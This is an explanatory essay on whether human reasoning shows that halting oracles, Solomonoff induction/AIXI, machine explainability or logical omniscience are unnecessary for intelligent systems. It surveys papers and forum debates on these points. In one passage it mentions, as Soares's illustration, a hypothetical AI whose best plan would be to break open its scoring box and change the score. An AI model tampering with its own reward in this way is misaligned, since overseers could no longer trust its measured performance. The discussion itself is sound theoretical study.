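# Human cognition as an existence proof against overly strong requirements on AI

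## The argument, and what it can and cannot show

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an actual example of it. In debates about artificial intelligence, the example is usually humans. A theorist claims that an AI must have some property X before it can reason well or should be trusted. A critic replies that the requirement is too strong because people manage the same task without X. Critics have made this reply to demands as different as perfect prediction and a guarantee that a machine will accept shutdown. The reply is sound against some requirements but not others, usually because of unstated premises.

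A short version of the argument appears in footnote 3 of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Marcello Herreshoff. They observe that humans run on ordinary physics, so an algorithm for general intelligence that needs a halting oracle is "making an overly strong demand". They did not oppose formal requirements in general, and the paper itself is about a formal problem, the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, which makes it hard for an agent that relies on proof to trust a successor like itself.

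### What a halting oracle would be

A function is computable if some program, with unlimited time and memory, works out its value correctly for every input. Even with unlimited resources, some easily stated functions are not computable. The best known comes from the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The English mathematician Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every case.

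Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "loops". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D, and no program can be right in every case. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether a program halts.

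Such a device can enter a theory of intelligence because ideal theories of rational choice set no limit on what an agent can work out. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes a statement. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action, the ideal agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its credence that the action will lead to that outcome, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a bet pays out if a certain program halts. An agent needs a halting oracle if it must hold credence 1 when the program halts and 0 when it does not, for every program anyone might offer, but not if it may hold a credence of 0.9 and turn out to be wrong. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a well-known ideal agent that no computer could run in full.

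The argument depends partly on the brain obeying "ordinary physics", which, so far as anyone knows, a computer could in principle simulate to whatever accuracy matters for thought. That is a hypothesis about nature, and a few people have left open the possibility that it is false. The philosopher Jack Copeland, for example, has treated machines that exploit uncomputable physical effects as a serious possibility for future technology. But nobody has found such an effect in neurons, and human behaviour doesn't seem to suggest one either, judging by how people deal with programs.

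### How people get by with programs

A simple program sets a counter to 1,000, subtracts one on each pass and stops at zero. Anyone who reads it can tell without running it that it will stop, and can explain why. The counter is a whole number that falls by one at every step, so it must eventually reach zero. Computer scientists call such a falling quantity a ranking function. The same explanation works for a counter that starts at a billion.

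Another program, hardly any longer, starts with a positive whole number N. If N is even, the program halves it; if N is odd, the program multiplies it by three and adds one. It stops on reaching 1. From 5 the sequence runs 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The German mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937 and conjectured that the program stops for every starting number. Computer searches have confirmed this for all numbers up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, but the conjecture has not been proved. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on formal mathematics, has a partial result from September 2026: a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps.

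In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a computer-checked refutation that briefly seemed to settle the question. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both the proof checker Lean and an independent checker accepted it. But the refutation was wrong, because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core of code on which all Lean's results depend. The developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that another user reduced the flaw to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and that a fix followed within an hour of that report. Much human competence with programs works this way, with people trusting fallible tools and other people catching and repairing the failures.

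People also avoid undecidable cases by choosing which programs to write. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends Turing's result from halting to behaviour in general. For any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing a password, no program can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explain in another footnote that this doesn't rule out verified software, because the theorem is about arbitrary programs and an engineer is free to write only those she can understand.

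Software tools that check whether programs terminate can similarly return "unknown" for some programs. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) point out that "proving termination is not always impossible". They note that a tool allowed to return "unknown" could trivially do so every time. The useful work is in returning it less often, which their method does for large programs by building the termination proof from separate pieces.

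Language models now show much the same mixture of skill and gaps. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave several models 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition and had them judge whether each one stops on every input. The competition's scoring favours caution. A correct verdict of "terminates" scores two points, "unknown" scores zero, and a verdict of "terminates" for a program that can run forever loses 32 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, would have placed second and third among the specialised tools. The researchers drew ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" whenever the answers conflicted; for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, this rule raised the score from 225 to 2,895. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. Programmers, too,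 are sometimes sure that code will hang but cannot prove it. These models run on ordinary computers, which makes it even less plausible that human skill with programs depends on anything uncomputable.

### The form of the argument

In general terms the argument runs:

- Humans do task T at level L.
- Humans lack X.
- Therefore X is not necessary for doing T at level L.

In the halting-oracle case, T is general intelligence, L is the human level and X is the oracle. The step to the conclusion is valid. Anyone who calls X necessary claims that whatever does T at level L has X. In symbols, ∀a (T(a) → X(a)), where T(a) means that a does the task at level L. One counterexample is enough to make this universal claim false, and humans are one if they do the task at that level and lack X. The critic does not need to know how humans do it, which helps because nobody has a full theory of how they do.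 But an engineer can learn from the argument only that intelligence without a halting oracle is possible, not how to build it.

A theorist can avoid this objection by making a narrower claim, for example that X is necessary only for machines that act solely on what they can prove. Humans are not machines of that kind, so they are not a counterexample. The theorist would then have to argue separately for building such machines. Human performance must also reach the level L that the requirement concerns. People can prove that some programs halt, but this does not refute a requirement that concerns all programs.

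Turing saw early that the level of the requirement matters. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Results such as the halting theorem apply to machines that must always answer and never err, so they do not limit how intelligent a machine may be if it sometimes guesses and gets things wrong. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) addressed what he called the mathematical objection, that such limits show machines to be inferior to minds. He granted that every particular machine has limits, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them and that people often give wrong answers too.

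The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, reasoned from human ability in the opposite direction. Kurt Gödel had shown that for any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's mind is not F. Since the same reasoning applies to any other such system, they concluded that the mind is not a computer program. They and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could all accept that if a task needs something uncomputable and humans do the task, then humans have something uncomputable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deny that humans have it and conclude that intelligence does not need it, while Lucas and Penrose conclude that humans do have it, because they think seeing that G is true requires it. The usual reply to Lucas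 and Penrose disputes that mathematicians can see this. Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To assert G outright, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody has shown that people can know this about a system rich enough to capture their own reasoning. That reply seems right, and it does not undermine the halting-oracle argument.

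### From "not necessary" to "leave it out"

Critics often want to conclude not only that X is unnecessary but also that designers should drop it. For a halting oracle, the second conclusion follows without further argument, because nobody can build one. But most of the disputed properties are only difficult, resource-intensive or partly attainable, and for those the second conclusion needs further premises. For example, the fact that birds fly without propellers shows that flight doesn't require propellers, but it gives an aircraft designer no reason to remove them.

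An engineer who argues from the human case to a design without X assumes that her system faces the same task as people, at the same level of performance. She also assumes that the machine will have whatever lets people get by without X, and that a failure rate society tolerates in people will be tolerable in the machine. Finally, she assumes that X's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and that nobody wanted X for a purpose other than making the machine competent. Apart from the balance of drawbacks and benefits, which varies from case to case, these assumptions can be put as five questions.

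1. Do humans reach the level demanded? Programmers verify some code and overlook bugs in the rest. Their record cannot refute a requirement for software that must never fail.
2. Do humans lack X, or do they have a substitute? A human substitute is whatever people have in place of X that lets them do the task, such as innate drives, shared assumptions or institutions. Programmers have no halting oracle, but they do have ranking functions, permission to say "I don't know", and colleagues who check their work.
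3. Would the AI have that substitute? An engineer's freedom to write only code she understands is of little help with a neural network, because a training process sets its internal values and nobody writes them by hand.
4. Are power, scale and stakes comparable? One person's misjudgement usually stays local. Thousands of copies of a single model can make the same misjudgement on the same day.
5. Do designers want X inside the machine, or as a tool or an assurance for themselves? A bridge contains no knowledge of mechanics, and its engineer still does the calculations.

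Designers' needs are the easiest of these to overlook, because the human example is about what happens inside a competent agent, and people did not design themselves. In one dispute about explanations, the two sides have different users of X in mind.

### Explanations from machines and from people

Many regulators and researchers want AI systems that make important decisions to be explainable, and some want their inner workings open to inspection. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) consider much of this a double standard. They cite a British House of Lords committee, which held that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be deployed unless it can fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions, even if that delays the use of neural networks. Human decision-makers do not meet this standard. Loan officers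 judge applicants partly by their clothes and grooming. People misjudge their own motives and make up reasons afterwards, and prejudicial publicity sways judges about as much as it does jurors. A judge can state how much weight each factor received in sentencing, but the mental process that set those weights stays hidden.

People still accept human decisions because they receive reasons. Zerilli and colleagues describe these reasons using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between levels of explanation. A design-level explanation describes how a thing's parts work together. An intentional-level explanation refers to beliefs and desires, for example that Mary stayed home on Saturday because she is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would not help anyone understand why she stayed in. By the same reasoning, a driver who misses the cheapest insurance rate should hear something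 like "you would have qualified if no more than 10% of your driving took place at night", and has no use for a description of the network's internals.

This argument is an existence proof with inspectable workings as X, and it is a good one for the person affected by a decision. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with a case in which somebody else needs the explanation. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, an automatic stability system pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor misreported its angle. All 189 people on board died. At the intentional level, the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description is accurate but doesn't help anyone trying to prevent another crash, who needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that people also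 look below the level of reasons to explain human behavior when something has malfunctioned, as when a neurological disorder makes a patient swear involuntarily. But with people there is seldom much to find at that level, since nobody can yet infer intentions from a brain's wiring, and there is even less that anyone could change. Because designers can change an algorithm, they are more responsible for what it does than for what another person does, and that responsibility justifies a stricter default.

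The two positions conflict less than their authors suggest. People make acceptable decisions without anyone inspecting their brains, so inspection is not necessary for acceptable decisions. This does not settle whether an engineer should inspect a machine before passengers board. Zerilli and colleagues come close to granting this when they allow that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They give less weight to the objection that one algorithm can rule over millions. They reply that a supreme court does too, and that higher stakes call for more transparency from whoever decides, human or machine. That is a fair answer about what the public is owed, but it does not weaken an engineer's reason to look for a fault before thousands of machines share it.

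Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is less secure. They imagine a network that recognises dogs by combining 1,200 pixel values arithmetically in a way that matches no human concept. They argue that one cannot honestly attribute a belief about dogs to such a network, and that a simplified account in everyday terms may misdescribe what it computes, so only a design-level explanation remains. But engineers could trace the Boeing failure to a sensor because the system had been designed part by part. For a large trained network, the design-level account may amount to a list of numbers, which could be about as useful to an investigator as a map of the judge's neurons. How much designers gain by looking inside a network depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find there, and the opacity of human brains is no evidence about that either way.

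## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: learning without an uncomputable ideal

People are good at learning from experience, but nobody can carry out the best-known mathematical ideal of learning, which the researcher Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of data will continue by considering every program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with planning to define an ideal agent, AIXI. Human learning shows that a mind can learn without computing either of them. It is less clear whether this also counts against studying them, and researchers have argued about that for years.

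### The sum over programs

Let x be the string of bits observed so far. Solomonoff's prior gives x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and every program runs on one fixed universal machine, which can run any program. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes M(x) as the chance that the machine's output starts with x when coin flips supply the program. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and each further bit halves that chance. Dividing M(xb) by M(x) gives the predicted probability that the next bit is b.

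Suppose the data are 01010 and only three programs reproduce them.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01, repeated for ever | 1 |
| B | 7 bits | 1/128 | 01010, then only zeros | 0 |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 01010, repeated for ever | 0 |

The weights add up to 11/256, and A accounts for 8/256 of that. The next bit is therefore 1 with probability 8/11, or about 73%. If a 1 appears, B and C drop out. If a 0 appears, A drops out and the odds are two to one for B over C. B and C disagree about the bit after that. The real sum works the same way with infinitely many programs.

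Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method learns fast. If a computable random process generates the data, and the shortest program describing that process is K bits long, the squared differences between the method's predictions and the true probabilities add up, on average, to at most about 0.35 × K plus a constant. For a process with a 1,000-bit description, this limit is roughly 350 however long the sequence runs, so the differences must shrink towards zero.

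AIXI extends the weighting from data to environments. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Let q be any program for an environment that fits the agent's whole history, and let p be a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. AIXI finds the policy with the largest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q), summed over every such q,

where V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q up to a chosen horizon. It takes that policy's next action, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

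Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but an agent that acts cannot have a guarantee as strong as a predictor's. In his example, there are two possible worlds. In the first, a first action of 0 brings reward forever and a first action of 1 brings none. In the second, the rewards are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because its first action determines all its rewards before it can learn which world it is in.

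### Why nobody can compute it

Adding up M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x. Some programs run for years before they print anything, and others loop forever without printing anything. No general method can tell them apart, since such a method would solve the halting problem. A computer can instead run all the programs a few steps at a time and add each program's weight to a running total once it has printed x. The total only rises, and it approaches M(x). But nobody can tell how close it is, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one.

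Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, distinguish degrees of this difficulty. A prediction is a ratio of two rising totals, so it can move up or down as the computation continues, but it eventually settles on the right value. They call such a quantity limit computable. AIXI is not limit computable. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either will do, but establishing that they are tied may be beyond any finite computation. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. With a further change to how AIXI values the future, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version. They think this matters because an ideal that computers cannot even approach would be "useless to guide practical research".

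Hutter's computable version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. The algorithm first checks every proof of a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, AIXI-tl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that has such a proof.

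AIXI-tl needs about t × 2^l steps to choose each action. If l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ of them per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. So AIXI-tl is computable, but no more usable than AIXI. Hutter compared it to human deliberation, in which someone thinks of several responses, estimates their consequences in the time available and picks the best. People do this without AIXI-tl's proofs or exhaustive search.

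### What people have instead

People learn languages, trades and each other's habits, though their brains could not choose even one action by AIXI-tl's method. Learning and acting at the human level therefore does not require computing Solomonoff induction or AIXI, so computing either one is not a condition of intelligence.

Human learning shows that a mind need not run AIXI, but Hutter did not claim that it must. He offered AIXI as a possible definition of intelligence and as a model from which researchers could derive more specialised ones. Humans are not a counterexample to that proposal, since nobody thinks they predict as well as possible in every computable world.

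Hutter also describes how living things rely on inherited traits instead of a universal prior. A robot that started with no knowledge would drain its battery before learning to recharge it. Animals survive this early stage through reflexes, innate behaviour and internal rewards tied to the state of their organs, and human children also have years of protection. Hutter took seriously the possibility that intelligence depends heavily on this inheritance. Evolution has been an enormous search, and our genes may hold results that no short algorithm could rediscover in a reasonable time. If so, designers could not get efficient intelligence by starting from a simple formula and speeding it up. Humans would still be a valid existence proof, but only for learners that start with a great deal of knowledge.

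### Solving it first with unlimited computing power

A mind's designers may find the formula useful even if the mind itself can do without it. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended this kind of research in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He looked for problems that researchers could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they could use brute force on a computer the size of Jupiter. He distinguished these from problems that people know how to solve in principle and only need a practical method for.

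Soares used computer vision as an example of a problem solved in principle. He imagined an indestructible box that shows a scene, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A program could treat every Turing machine up to some size as a hypothesis about the box and discard those that conflict with its record. It would then weight the remaining hypotheses by simplicity and give the answers they predict will score well. This is a bounded version of AIXI. The box has to be indestructible because the highest-scoring plan might otherwise be to open it and change the score. But Soares thought that nobody could yet write a program to fill the universe with diamond, even by brute force, partly because the program could not look inside such hypotheses for carbon atoms.

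His main precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. One of his reasons was that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas chess moves don't. The Turk was a hoax, but this reason was wrong. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching the tree of all continuations. No computer could finish that search, but programmers now knew what they were trying to approximate. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which searched only part of the tree, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

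Kasparov did not search the full game tree, so grandmaster chess does not require it. The idea of the full tree was still useful to programmers because they could approximate the search with little compute by covering only part of the tree. In his paper on chess, Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached. The chess example therefore supports studying AIXI only if AIXI also has approximations that take little compute, and AIXI-tl is not one.

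Probability theory may be a better precedent. Soares pointed out that nobody tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but that researchers who know the theory can check whether a system gives some hypothesis a prior probability of zero. If it does, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

### Replies from Cannell and Sotala

Soares also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where several readers objected in the comments. Jacob Cannell suggested that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. Cannell argued that a planner with such power would naturally project its model of the world far into the future, where the possibilities multiply exponentially, and someone would then have to define what is good across all of them. Cannell preferred to start with a small model and extend it together with the values, as happens in children. Soares replied that anyone with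 too much computing power could choose not to use it.

Kaj Sotala replied that the assumption could still lead researchers to focus on the wrong problems. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can use a single model of the world at the finest level of detail. A theorist who has AIXI in mind will therefore ask what happens to a goal about carbon atoms if the one true model turns out not to contain them as basic objects. A reasoner with limited resources instead switches between models, using a detailed one only where the extra precision justifies the computing time. Sotala thought the real problem was how to make "carbon" refer to the right thing in each of these models, and he expected AI developers to solve it anyway while building capable systems.

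Soares had also used the human example on this point. He wrote that people start with a world of rocks and other people, and later learn that these consist of atoms, and that atoms consist of smaller particles. This shows that modelling the world at several levels is possible, but he did not know how to formalise it. Sotala's reply doesn't explain how this works either, but it gives a good reason to expect that the explanation will assume limited resources from the start, and so to doubt that removing those limits simplifies the problem.

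Cannell compared AI with computer graphics, where engineers combine many special-purpose approximations and judge a new technique by trying it out. To simulate an infinite world, a programmer needs an algorithm whose computing requirements do not depend on the size of the world, and a bigger computer does not help find one. Soares replied by citing the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-built databases by improvised rules. Their builders could also have said that exact solutions were impossible and that only complicated heuristics remained. But Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent variables as points in a network and direct dependence as links between them. Researchers can use these models to calculate how evidence about one variable should change the probabilities of the others. Soares thought the models had replaced a whole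 class of improvised methods and that AI was still missing other tools of that kind.

Cannell disputed the history, arguing that graphical models quickly took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, vision and speech recognition, hand-built systems lasted for decades until neural networks began to replace them. His account of what engineers used seems more accurate, but it does not make theory useless. A commenter writing as Squark noted that the choice between exact and approximate methods is separate from the choice between theory and experiment. Complexity theory contains many theorems about approximate algorithms.

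Soares also wondered how a programmer from the future would explain the way her AI models the world. She might say only that it was a big neural network she had trained for a long time. Cannell also expected neural networks, but thought engineers would know in some detail what the circuits were doing. The leading systems of 2026 are large trained networks, but their developers understand them much less well than Cannell expected.

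### Dewey's assessment and the uses of theory

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, assessed MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design, which sought a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and decide, perhaps something like an improved AIXI. Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix its problems or avoid them by design. He considered AIXI and Solomonoff induction particularly strong examples of descriptions that had not been applied in this way. He gave such research about a 10% chance of being very helpful, partly because he thought it more promising to train machines to reason in ways that people approve of. He still favoured funding some of it, since few others were likely to.

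How much the missing precedents matter depends on what the theory is supposed to do. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, reads Dewey as doubting that even a precise theory of rationality would help to align real systems. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguish several aims that supporters had conflated. Some hoped only to become less confused about reasoning. Others wanted a theory precise enough to build at least one well-understood agent from the ground up. A still more ambitious aim was to predict the behaviour of any agent, including a neural network that nobody understands. Dewey's objection is strong against this last aim, because a theory that covers every agent should already work for existing systems, but it is weak against the hope of becoming less confused, which does not require applying a complete theory.

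### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Since 2017 the ideal has become more closely connected to real systems. A language model learns by predicting text from a great many sources, and training penalises it by −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what came next. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source ν, chosen with probability w(ν). A network that made the average penalty as small as possible would predict with the mixture

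ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x), summed over all sources ν.

In effect, it would infer which source the text came from, based on how common each source is and how well each fits the text so far. If the sources are all the computable processes, and a source's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest description, this mixture is Solomonoff's predictor.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) traces this way of explaining language models' abilities to a 2024 paper by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, who proposed training networks on the output of programs with limited length and running time, then gradually relaxing the limits. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) sets the idea in a broader theory of compression but leaves open what happens when training is imperfect, as it always is in practice.

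Li and Teng give a partial answer. Suppose a network's expected total penalty exceeds the ideal predictor's by η bits. The network's additional squared error is then at most about 0.69 × η on average, with each source weighted by its proportion in training. For a single source of weight w, however, it can be as large as roughly η/w.

Their proof uses a network that fails only after a rare opening. Suppose this opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, and the network matches the ideal predictor except that it gives even odds on each of the 10,000 bits after the opening. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average penalty, which is too little to notice. But in an environment that always produces this opening and then a fixed continuation, those predictions have a total squared error of 5,000. If the ideal predictor gives that environment a weight of one in a million, its own total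 error there stays below 14.

Li and Teng think this helps to explain why models with excellent benchmark results can do badly in unusual situations. Their theorem shows that a network with almost perfect training results could have such gaps, but not that actual language models do. They also show that if a neglected kind of task is given a fixed share of the training data, the resulting guarantee depends on that share rather than on how rare the task was. Engineers already followed this practice, and the theory gives a sensible reason for it.

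The puzzle-solving system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) comes closer to what Dewey was looking for. Its designers started from the equivalence between ideal prediction and ideal compression, and tried to approximate the best possible compression algorithm with a neural network. Solomonoff's theory gave them a target but doesn't specify which network to use.

Researchers disagree about how well ordinary language models fit the theory. Wan and Mei (2025) argue that they do in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small models could learn to handle several kinds of data well but generally transferred poorly to kinds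 they had not trained on. A universal predictor would adapt to any computable source. Large foundation models transfer better, so part of the shortfall may be due to size.

Dewey's finding therefore needs some qualification today. Researchers use the ideal to analyse trained networks, and it has inspired at least one design, but none of this work derives a powerful system from the axioms or uses them to fix one.

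### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI has another defect that more computing power would not fix. Every hypothesis it considers is a program, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. People reason about a world that includes themselves. They know that a blow to the head would impair their thinking, and they plan around others who are planning around them. The human example supports the theorists' search for something better, because it shows that a kind of reasoning AIXI leaves out is possible.

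One repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. If a program does the opposite of what the oracle outputs, like program D in the halting proof, the oracle answers at random. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving AIXI this device, partly because one such oracle is limit computable, which makes the resulting agent easier to approximate than AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops agents that model themselves as part of the universe. When several of these agents interact, their hypotheses include the universe that contains them all, and their behaviour settles into a form of equilibrium.

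These agents still need unlimited computation, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats as the main remaining limitation of the reflective approach. Because of this limitation, it is unclear, for example, how such an agent would improve itself. The theory also does little to help a reasoner that must bet on the result of a calculation before it has time to finish it. People face this situation all the time, and MIRI researchers designed a separate method for it, logical induction, in 2016.

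## Logical omniscience: reasoning without knowing every consequence

Someone who bets on the result of a long calculation before finishing it is uncertain about a matter of logic. Thinking for longer will reduce this uncertainty, but observing more of the world won't. Standard probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty because it requires logical omniscience, which is certainty about every logical truth and every consequence of one's beliefs. People reason well without logical omniscience, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s that the requirement is therefore too strong, though they have found it much harder to agree on a replacement.

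### From the axioms to omniscience

On the usual account, a person's credences are rational only if they obey the axioms of probability. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states three:

1. Every logical truth has probability 1.
2. No statement has a negative probability.
3. If two statements are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

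The first axiom already demands certainty about every logical truth, however hard it is to recognise. The demand about consequences takes a few more lines. Since "B or not-B" is a logical truth, P(B) and P(not-B) add up to 1, and neither can exceed 1. Now suppose that A entails B. Then A and not-B are incompatible, so

P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1.

Replacing P(not-B) with 1 − P(B) gives P(A) ≤ P(B). A consequence is at least as probable as any claim that entails it, so anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem.

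*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to illustrate the problem. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Someone who has never calculated that far would sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a 10% probability.

Allowing such credences while keeping the rule about consequences leads to absurdity. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski consider whether the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) digit of π is odd. A credence of 0.5 seems right for both "odd" and "even". But one of these is logically false, and in standard logic a logical falsehood implies every claim, including that a given bet will win $1 billion. A bettor who follows the rule must then give at least 0.5 credence to winning, and should pay up to $500 million for the bet.

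The history of Fermat's last theorem shows the same clash. In 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but it contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor the following year. The theorem had followed from the accepted axioms all along, so everyone who ever doubted it broke the rule about consequences. The mathematicians who waited in 1993 for experts to check the proof also broke the rule, while anyone who became certain at once because of the faulty argument followed it.

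No machine could meet the requirement either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute a probability function that obeys the addition rule and gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. With such a program, someone could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far kept a positive joint probability. This would settle every arithmetical question without contradiction, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Some functions of this kind are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the correct values, but Mercier and his co-authors consider them useless to finite beings because nobody can tell at any stage how close the estimates are.

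Full logical omniscience is therefore like a halting oracle in that no human has it if brains run on ordinary physics. In that case, human reasoning is a sound counterexample to any theory that requires full logical omniscience for competent reasoning.

### Hacking and Garber

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a version of this objection in 1967 and proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory of probability. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, explain that Hacking's theory replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A statement is personally possible for someone if she cannot rule it out with her information and deductive ability. She must be certain of a statement only if she can rule out its negation. A number theorist in 1990 could not rule out that Fermat's Last Theorem was false, so she was free to give it a credence of 0.9.

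In 1983, Daniel Garber addressed a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. When general relativity explained it, physicists counted this strongly in the new theory's favour. In standard probability theory, however, a fact that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber answered that physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that general relativity entails the shift. To allow for such learning, he restricted a person's credences to the sentences relevant to the problem and treated "A entails B" as a further sentence that could have any credence between 0 and 1.

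Ellery Eells criticised both proposals in 1985. Garber's theory requires certainty about logical truths far too complicated for anyone to recognise, because his restricted language still contains every combination of its sentences that "and", "or" and "not" can form. Hacking's theory requires too little, because he deliberately left personal possibility as a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions". A person need not accept even the most trivial consequence of what she believes, so someone who thinks "sunny and windy" is more likely than "sunny" counts as rational if she hasn't noticed the inconsistency.

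### Omniscience as an ideal

Other philosophers accept that nobody is logically omniscient but keep the requirement as an ideal. David Christensen, one of its main defenders, imagines a hiker, Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Kelly is plainly irrational, and in Christensen's view a thinker who never failed in this way would be logically omniscient. He compares this ideal to perfect play in chess, which is beyond any human, though we still understand how Garry Kasparov falls short of it.

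Human limits do not refute this kind of ideal, since its defenders never claimed that people reach it or need it to think well. A critic has to show that omniscience is the wrong ideal, as Dogramaci tries to do. He argues that rationality does not require unlimited memory or speed, and that a norm such as "Calculate faster!" belongs to a theory of the ideally fast calculator. He also borrows Gilbert Harman's point that drawing every available conclusion would clutter the mind with trivia. On Dogramaci's version, a person must accept a simple consequence of what she knows only if she is interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. He thinks the chess comparison fails because a player has to move on every turn, while a thinker may have no opinion.

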